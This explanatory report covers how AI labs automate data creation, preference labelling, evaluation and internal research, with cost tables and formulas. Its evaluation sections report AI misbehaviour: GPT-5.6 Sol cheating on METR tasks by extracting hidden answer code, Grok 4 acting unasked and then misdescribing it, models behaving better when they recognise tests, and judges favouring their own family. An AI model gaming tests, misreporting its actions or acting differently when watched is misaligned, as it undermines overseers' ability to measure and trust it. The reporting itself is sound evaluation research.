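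Researchers still use the FineWeb-Edu method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies it to German, using a newer Llama model to score 500,000 pages. People may label very few texts by hand. For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), researchers labelled 50 texts, added 50 translated ones that already had scores, and used these 100 to choose the model that labelled the rest.

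### Writing example answers

After pre-training, laboratories teach a model to follow instructions by training it on examples of good answers. At first, people wrote these answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used around 13,000 prompts at this stage, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

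A laboratory can now train a model on answers written by a stronger one. In 2023, Stanford researchers built the training set for their model Alpaca from 175 tasks written by people. An OpenAI model expanded these into 52,000 examples for less than $500.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used this approach on a larger scale in 2025. To train its reasoning model R1, it collected about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which involved reasoning. For these, an earlier version of the model wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) cites this work as evidence that AI can already create datasets. People still cleaned up the few thousand examples used to start the process. People are also hard to replace in subjects where no existing model gives answers worth imitating.

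### Judging answers

It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person ranks them.
2. The laboratory trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*. For every pair, training reduces −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where answer 1 is the one the person preferred and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more, the reward model puts the chance that a person would prefer it at 88%.
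3. The language model writes new answers and learns to increase r − β log(π/π₀). Here π is the probability it now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

People judge answers only in the first step, and the reward model can then score as many as the laboratory wants. Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reward model can't learn a single clear standard from them.

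Anthropic replaced people in part of the first step as well. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that relies on a short list of written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers then train it on the rewritten answers. Next, it writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The researchers train the reward model on these choices, and the rest works as in RLHF.

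People still wrote the principles and judged helpfulness. The reward model learned from about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people, so people supplied over 40% of the total.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training on a model's preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time. The RLHF model's summaries were preferred to the starting model's 73% of the time, too small a difference to show that either method was better. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of the RLAIF model's replies were judged harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF model's.

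Human and model labels are not always interchangeable. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and found that sending selected comparisons to people and the rest to a model worked better than using only people or only a model. A model judge can also favour whichever answer comes first, so Lee and colleagues had theirs judge every pair in both orders.

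### The bill for a million comparisons

Lee and colleagues also estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human, based on Google's price list for annotation, and about $0.06 with a model, at the prices OpenAI then charged for GPT-4. The model's figure covers two runs, needed because of the order problem, in each of which it read 830 tokens and wrote 61.

Those prices are now out of date. The same 1,782 tokens would cost less than a fifth of a cent at 99 cents per million tokens, the level that the index in the ITPro article reached in September 2026. The index does not give the price of any particular judge, and a model that reasons at length uses many more tokens.

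Expert comparisons have no standard price, so the last row below is based on a hypothetical lawyer who earns $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to compare two contract reviews. Mercor, which supplies such experts, pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that ratio, a laboratory would pay $150 an hour, or $37.50 per comparison.

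| Who compares the answers | Cost of one comparison | Cost of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotator, 2023 price | $0.67 | $670,000 |
| GPT-4, 2023 price | $0.06 | $60,000 |
| Model using 1,782 tokens, September 2026 index | $0.0018 | $1,800 |
| Model using 10,000 tokens, September 2026 index | $0.01 | $10,000 |
| Lawyer, assumed pay and time | $37.50 | $37.5 million |

For simple comparisons, the saving is now so large that even a much worse model judge could be worth using, provided its mistakes aren't consistently biased. Training averages out random errors across a million labels, but a consistent preference for long or flattering answers would pass into the new model.

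### Rewards computed by a program

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answers. DeepSeek used such checks to train R1-Zero, an experimental model it published alongside R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a pre-trained model and used only reinforcement learning, with no example answers. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem. A program compared each final answer with the known solution or, for code, ran it against tests. It also checked that the reasoning and the answer were in the required format.

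Each attempt's reward *rᵢ* was then measured against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

As with Zoph and Le's controller, training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, *A* is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A laboratory therefore needs harder tasks as its models improve.

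R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek avoided using a reward model in this training because a language model trained heavily against one can learn to exploit its flaws.

The method removes the human judge only for tasks a program can check, so it works for solving equations but not for writing a persuasive legal letter. R1-Zero's reasoning shows the problem, since it was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek added example answers and a reward for keeping to one language. It also used reward models trained on preferences to judge helpfulness and harmlessness.

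Even when a program checks the answers, people have usually written the problems and the tests, and they make mistakes. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, after it found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, 虎嗅网 reports. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. A faulty test used in training could penalize correct answers thousands of times.

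Researchers also disagree about how much a model learns this way. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, with enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with program-checked rewards. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do. But Nvidia researchers then reported in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions the original model never found. If they are right, the supply of varied tasks matters a great deal.

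### The market for tasks and experts

Laboratories used to buy mostly labels for pictures and text. 虎嗅网 describes a shift towards tasks, environments and verifiers. An environment is a simulated workplace where an agent can practise, such as a copy of an accounting program with made-up invoices. A verifier is the program or set of scoring rules that determines whether the agent succeeded. Suppliers now build the environments, recruit experts and write the scoring rules.

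Data companies also sell records of real work. Industry sources told 虎嗅网 that a record of how someone used an application can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a record of a complete job around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). The French company OOAK sells real company records for training agents (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*). Its rival Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data within twelve months, with financing from Citi and Hercules (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*).

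Mercor's growth suggests how strong the demand is. It earned $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of that came from companies that develop general-purpose models. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor's valuation doubled in about a year. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) cites the chief executive's claim of $3 billion in annualized sales (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve).

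The table adds figures for four competitors. Those for Handshake come from The Information, and those for Micro1 come from the business site Inc. Russia, which cites TechCrunch. The 2024 figures for Surge AI and Scale AI come from the Reuters journalists Vinn and Hu (2025). Scale AI's 2026 figure is an estimate from Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026), and Mercor's 2025 figure also comes from Sacra. Surge AI's 2025 revenue is the least certain figure because it comes from a little-known outlet (Moreau, 2026, *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*).

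| Company | Earlier revenue | Later revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $760 million annualized, end of 2025 | $3 billion annualized, November 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Handshake (AI training only) | $550 million annualized, January 2026 | Nearly $1 billion annualized, later in 2026 | Not available |
| Micro1 | $100 million annualized, about eight months earlier | $500 million annualized, August 2026 | $500 million, September 2025 |
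| Surge AI | Over $1 billion in 2024 | $1.4 billion in 2025 | $24 billion, Forbes estimate, November 2026 |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | $1.5 billion annualized, April 2026 | $29 billion, June 2025 |

Annualized figures can exaggerate growth when one month is unusually good. The figures for Mercor, Handshake and Micro1 are also gross sales, which include the money passed on to experts. Micro1 keeps only $150 to $200 million of its $500 million. But gross sales are the better measure of how much customers spend on this kind of data.

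AI laboratories still spend much less on data than on computing. Mercor's $3 billion from all its customers is 6% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI alone has committed to compute for 2026. Inc. Russia reports that some researchers think spending on data could one day match spending on compute. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell how close the two amounts are, and Cunningham and colleagues list the share of research budgets that goes to data among the biggest unknowns.

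### Why cheap labels and expensive experts grow together

Laboratories have little reason to buy a label from a person when a model can produce the same label for a fraction of a cent. They pay people for work their models can't yet do, which usually requires knowledge the models lack. The price per piece of human work therefore rises as the routine work disappears.

Cheap judging also makes each expert task more useful. Suppose a task costs $1,500 to build and a model attempts it 10,000 times during training, so the human work costs $0.15 per attempt. If people also judged every attempt at $0.67 each, the laboratory would pay another $6,700 and might decide not to build the task. Automating the judging makes it worthwhile to buy more tasks, which laboratories need once their models have mastered the old ones.

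Training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold each year, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argued that human data could grow much more slowly if models generated their own reasoning data. The report also expected specialist data to become more valuable.

Data suppliers are automating too, so their growing sales don't prove that people are doing a growing share of the work. Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Micro1 uses models to write descriptions of videos, and earns gross margins of 80–90% on ready-made data that it can sell to several customers. 虎嗅网 also reports claims that some suppliers get experts to put their names to synthetic data. Buyers now train models with and without a dataset to see whether it helps, and have blacklisted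 some suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

Models may also take over from people in creating tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a single model invent programming problems and solve them, while a program ran the code to check both. The model matched or beat comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But this works because a computer can check the answers by running the code. The method offers no obvious way to invent a realistic legal dispute and know how a good lawyer would handle it. Even so, Mercor is preparing for change. It bought Deeptune, a company that designs practice environments, and expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

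### Does training on model output damage models?

If models write more and more of the data, their mistakes could build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later generations were worse at predicting real text and produced more nonsense.

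Rare information disappears first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't pass it on, so no later generation recovers it.

In the main experiment, each generation was trained without any of the original text. When the researchers kept 10% of it in every round, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) centred their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, on this point, arguing that new synthetic data is usually added to existing human data rather than replacing it.

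In linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first if each generation trains only on the output of the one before. If all earlier data stays in the training set, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

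Keeping the real data prevents runaway errors, but it doesn't make synthetic data as good as real data. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues show that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can set a limit beyond which a larger dataset no longer helps. This failure is milder than the nonsense output that Shumailov and colleagues reported, although both papers call it "collapse". In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), some of the same researchers found that even an imperfect verifier can prevent this loss by removing bad examples. DeepSeek uses the same approach when it keeps only correct answers.

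Mixtures of human-written and model-written text give the best training results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1,000 language models trained for the study. Web text rephrased by a model was no better on its own than ordinary web text. But when one-third of the text was rephrased and two-thirds was ordinary, large training runs needed only a fifth to a tenth as long to reach the same accuracy in predicting text as runs on ordinary text alone. Textbook-style material written by a model did notably worse when used alone. A laboratory can therefore get much more out of its human-written text by adding model-written text, but it still has good reason to keep the original.

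## How has evaluation moved from people to models?

A laboratory that changes a model's design or training data has to find out whether the model got better. People used to do most of this work, writing the test problems, solving them to set a standard and grading the models' answers. But a training run produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and a laboratory may want to test each one. As models improve, informative test tasks also take longer, and fewer people know enough to grade the answers.

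Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing the best models once those models solve nearly every problem, and somebody then has to write a harder test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) noted that benchmarks were reaching this point more and more quickly.

### What it costs to time an expert

That paper proposed a measure meant to last longer, the time horizon, which METR updates as new models appear. It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

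P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function that reward models use. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

A reliable estimate of *h* requires tasks both shorter and longer than *h*, and long tasks are scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of these and used estimates for the rest. According to The Decoder, only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

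Suppose METR wanted to add 30 tasks that each take an expert 16 hours, with three experts attempting each task. That would take 1,440 hours and cost $216,000 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. Only successful attempts count, so if a third of the experts failed after a full 16 hours, METR would need 2,160 hours to get three successes per task, which would cost $324,000.

This is about the cost of leaving a 10,000-chip cluster idle for one night in the earlier example, so a large laboratory could easily afford it. Time is a bigger problem, because ten experts working eight hours a day would need 27 working days, more than five weeks. According to METR's January figures, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the best models' horizon would grow by about a third before the experts finished. If each task took 160 hours, about a month's work, the same ten people would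 need more than a year.

METR's evaluation of a model involves about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but the evaluation usually takes one to two weeks because METR's systems break down, tasks need fixing, and several people check the runs that a language model or a keyword search has flagged as possible cheating. By May 2026, METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the winter in which the larger suite came out, and already describes that suite as nearly saturated.

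Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) identifies two further problems with tests of AI research, cost and realism. Realistic experiments need a lot of chips, and the most important research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it.

### How a model judge grades

A model judge can read an answer in seconds. It usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether a medical reply gives the right dose and tells the patient when to go to hospital. The judge receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points. In a comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one.

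Developers should calibrate a judge before relying on it. People grade a sample of answers, and the developers revise the judge's instructions until its grades come close to the human grades. They then test the judge on human-graded answers they held back. For this test, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring separately how often the judge passes good answers and how often it rejects bad ones.

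The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and a person give the same grade, but this can flatter a poor judge. If each of them passes 80% of answers at random, they will still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

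Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree on 84% of answers when chance alone would produce 68%, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of model judges, found that kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on one widely used test of chat models.

Agreement between model judges and human experts varies a lot by subject. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and medical experts across ten earlier studies. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 reached only 0.48 when judging suggestions for improving software interfaces, while the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The human experts agreed with each other only at 0.72, so no judge could be expected to do much better than that.

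A model judge's average agreement with people can also hide serious weaknesses on particular criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used a majority vote of three models to grade replies to users with signs of psychosis. The vote's agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. Agreement also depends on which human standard is used. In one study in the healthcare review, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

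Some errors run consistently in one direction. The GPT-5.4 judge was too lenient at first, approving 43% of the cases people had rejected. Adding one sentence asking for conservative judgments raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. Judges can also have position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order. *Reliability without Validity* found severe position bias in two judges that gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the same test, so repetition alone doesn't expose the problem. The same paper found very little bias towards long answers, a common worry about older judges, although it tested only one style of comparison.

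If a laboratory knows a judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Let *t* be the share of good answers the judge passes, *f* the share of bad answers it passes, and *m* the score it gives a model. The model's true success rate is then

s = (m − f) / (t − f)

A judge that passes 95% of good answers and 43% of bad ones might give a model a score of 75%. Correcting for the judge's errors, the model's true rate of good answers would be (0.75 − 0.43)/(0.95 − 0.43), or 62%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model's answers as on the answers people graded. It can fail when the judge and the model are related.

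### When a model family grades itself

Anthropic uses Claude to decide whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also produced the ratings in the company's index of automated research. A model trained on much the same data as the model it grades may share its misconceptions, and would then pass answers that contain them.

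*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers when judging, using criteria that a program could check, so it was clear which answers were wrong. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. Suppose a judge and a rival model each fail 40 of 100 criteria, and the judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures but 20% of the rival's. The judge would give itself 72 and the rival 68, although their answers are equally good. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the paper found that this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points.

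*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) asked eight models to rank anonymous answers to medical questions. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, and giving them a rubric made little difference to this gap.

But self-preference doesn't distort every evaluation. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign of it among its judges. The effect seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a laboratory can't assume from one such result that its own judge is safe to use.

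The bias matters more when a laboratory uses the scores to decide what to build. If it keeps whichever checkpoint its current model grades highest, it may select for answers that resemble that model's own. The selected checkpoint could then become the next judge, with the same preferences.

Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from several developers reduced self-preference without removing it. Models from different companies may still share mistakes, so the whole panel can agree on a wrong grade. Held-out human grades can expose these shared errors and show which judges deserve more weight. In *CAREBench*, agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.55 for a weighted panel and 0.50 when every judge counted equally.

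Where a task allows them, program checks avoid a judge's preferences entirely.

### An automated audit, step by step

Evaluators also want to know how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives users or takes drastic action nobody asked for. To find out, people used to build a simulated workplace, talk to the model in it and read the resulting transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that automates much of this:

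1. A researcher decides which behaviour to look for and writes a short description of a situation in which it might occur. Petri calls this a seed instruction.
2. An auditor, which is itself a language model, invents the details. It plays the user and simulates the tools and documents that the model under test can use.
3. The auditor talks to the model over many turns. If one approach leads nowhere, it can go back to an earlier point and try another.
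4. A judge picks out important passages from the transcript, then scores it on 36 dimensions, including deception and self-preservation.
5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and rewrites the seed instructions if necessary.

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions, using five models as auditors, which produced 7,770 transcripts. Many run to tens of thousands of tokens. If each were 20,000 tokens long, a person would need about an hour to read one and nearly four working years to read them all. Five models also served as judges, and Anthropic averaged their scores because it had found slight evidence that some favoured their own family.

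People still had to supply the ideas for audits. Anthropic found current models fairly weak at inventing an audit strategy from scratch, but good at producing variations on a seed instruction. Early auditor models asked leading questions, gave up too soon or pushed the model being tested until it did what they wanted, so researchers read transcripts and revised the auditors' instructions. Judge models sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned despite clear instructions in the rubric not to, apparently because they had found something else in it worth flagging.

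Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to reduce this with more realistic seed instructions and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which models said they were being tested by a median of 47%. Models may also notice a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes helped in those cases.

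After these changes, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because some of them missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and were surrounded by routine material. Researchers reached this explanation by reading the transcripts. The scores alone would have suggested that the models behaved better in realistic settings. Manual reading also showed that Grok 4's high score for deceiving users often came from one pattern, in which the model did something nobody had asked for and then misdescribed it when questioned.

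Petri is now a joint project of Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute's red team, and it has over 170 seed instructions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

### Three scores for one model

Fooling a scoring program may be easier for a model than solving the task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

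METR normally counts cheating as failure. For this model, that choice largely determined the result.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In 40-hour weeks, the estimates range from less than a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. The range is wide because few tasks are long enough to determine the upper part of the curve, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of them. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

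METR considers none of the three figures robust, so people had to make the final judgement. METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

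METR warns that further training might teach models to hide cheating better, so a lower detected rate in the next model would not necessarily mean that it cheats less.

### The repair of SWE-bench

A program can give the wrong grade even when the model being tested doesn't cheat. SWE-bench gives a model real faults in open-source software to fix, then runs tests the model hasn't seen. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems, with three experts on each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

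OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that found faults in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers examined each problem. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, even if all the unaudited ones are sound.

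OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 changed its approach over 15 turns, while a judge rated how much the replies revealed. All three models could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. People reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published.

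OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated each of them several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task.

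The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. The two groups differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts could be too low.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so a score of 80.3% means the model also passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what a test required or passed because the test was lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects'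 histories. The same caution applies to the SWE-Bench Pro scores of the self-improving coding agents described earlier.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for models. It expects agents to help find faults. Automatic scoring saves people from grading each answer, but they still have to check that the test grades correctly, and may have to check again when the models improve.

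### What checking costs when agents do it

Evaluation without people can also use a lot of computing power. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested agents that try to improve as they work through a series of tasks. The language model's weights stay fixed, while the agent changes its notes, skills or control software. The "tax" is the number of tokens the agent uses to make and test these changes, on top of those it uses for the tasks themselves.

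The experiment compared six methods on 105 software tasks and 89 command-line tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna as the underlying models. In three of the methods, agents verify a change by rerunning finished tasks with different versions of themselves. This verification accounts for 75% to 94% of the tax, the range given earlier, and 48% to 61% of all tokens, including those spent on the tasks. Agents did all the checking, so neither range compares the cost of human and automated evaluation.

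On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek's model, one method used 497 million tokens to retest old versions of its agent and only 182 million to do the 89 tasks. Each test was still small, because the methods checked changes on only the last two or four tasks. Suppose the current version solves half of all tasks and a new one solves 60%. If each attempts four tasks, the new version comes out ahead only 48% of the time. One of the methods kept the old version when the two tied.

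A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of the other three in all four combinations of model and task set, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the agent looked at its failures and revised a note of at most 2,048 tokens, without testing whether the new note was better. Some of the differences in accuracy were tiny, though. In one case, the difference between 78.7% and 77.5% was a single task out of 89.

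Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two models and one order of the command-line tasks. They also counted tokens, which differ in price. In two of the token-heavy methods, most of the tokens spent on verification were input tokens, which usually cost less than output tokens. A laboratory therefore can't use the results to predict what share of its budget verification will take when it trains a new model. But the results suggest that it should consider whether a test is informative enough to justify the compute before running it after every small change. The simple method could skip the extra tests partly because each task already came with a program that showed the agent whether it had failed.

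## How much of their own research do laboratories hand to AI?

Model judges also produce much of the evidence on how far the laboratories have automated their own research. Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed figures in 2026. Most of these measure how much code agents write, how long they run and which tasks they finish. They don't show whether AI improves faster as a result. METR's note on the expenditure horizon treats the use of AI and the speed of progress separately, and points out that faster progress becomes visible only once the improved models exist. Use is visible immediately, so there is far more data on it. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will keep pace with its measures of agent use.

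### Who writes the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic calculates the share of production lines that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the result conservative because the attribution misses some of Claude's lines and because other programs generated some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

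Claude's share of merged code could pass 80% even if people typed as much code as before. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic merged 100 lines a day in 2024. After the eightfold increase mentioned earlier, she would merge 800, of which Claude would write at least 640. That leaves up to 160 lines from people and other programs, more than the original 100. Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct and review, and one employee had written no code for about five months, so people probably do type less, though we can't work out how much less from Claude's share.

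Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If an agent writes 300 lines where an engineer would have needed 100, the count triples but the program does the same job. Some of the extra code comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building exploratory tools and doing long-postponed cleanup. This work has some value, but presumably less than the projects engineers had prioritized.

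Code output has also grown outside the AI laboratories. According to Anthropic, developers made about one billion commits on GitHub in 2025 and were making 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate. That increase probably overstates the growth in useful work.

Hindustan Times reported Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI now influences almost all code at the company. Based on this and the second-hand figures given earlier, AI's share of Google's coding could be nearly all, three-quarters or an eighth, depending on whether AI has to influence the code, write it or work with little human interaction. The lowest figure also depends on what counts as "little".

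### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Code is only part of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that is meant to cover all of it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records from July 2026, including messages on Slack, and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
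2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, from broad to specific. The 378 most specific kinds contain about 40 of the sampled tasks each, on average.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model used the findings to assign levels on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works on its own from start to finish).

According to the index, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August was at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level request, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work at AL4, and Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "drives" it. Both words suggest more independence than the definition of AL4 does, since a person still makes the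 request and supervises.

The share of work rated AL4 rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the work itself may have changed less suddenly. Ratings move in whole steps, so a task on which Claude gradually does more is added to the AL4 share only when it reaches that level. A single better model could move many tasks to AL4 at once. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, one step below, in August. The AL4 share could therefore rise quickly again, or stay where it is for a long time if those tasks need the kind of judgement that models lack.

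Any such percentage also depends on how tasks are weighted. If an agent answers 50 routine questions on the day a research lead decides whether to start a large training run, AI leads 98% of the tasks when each counts equally. Its share is much smaller if tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them or by how much money depends on the result.

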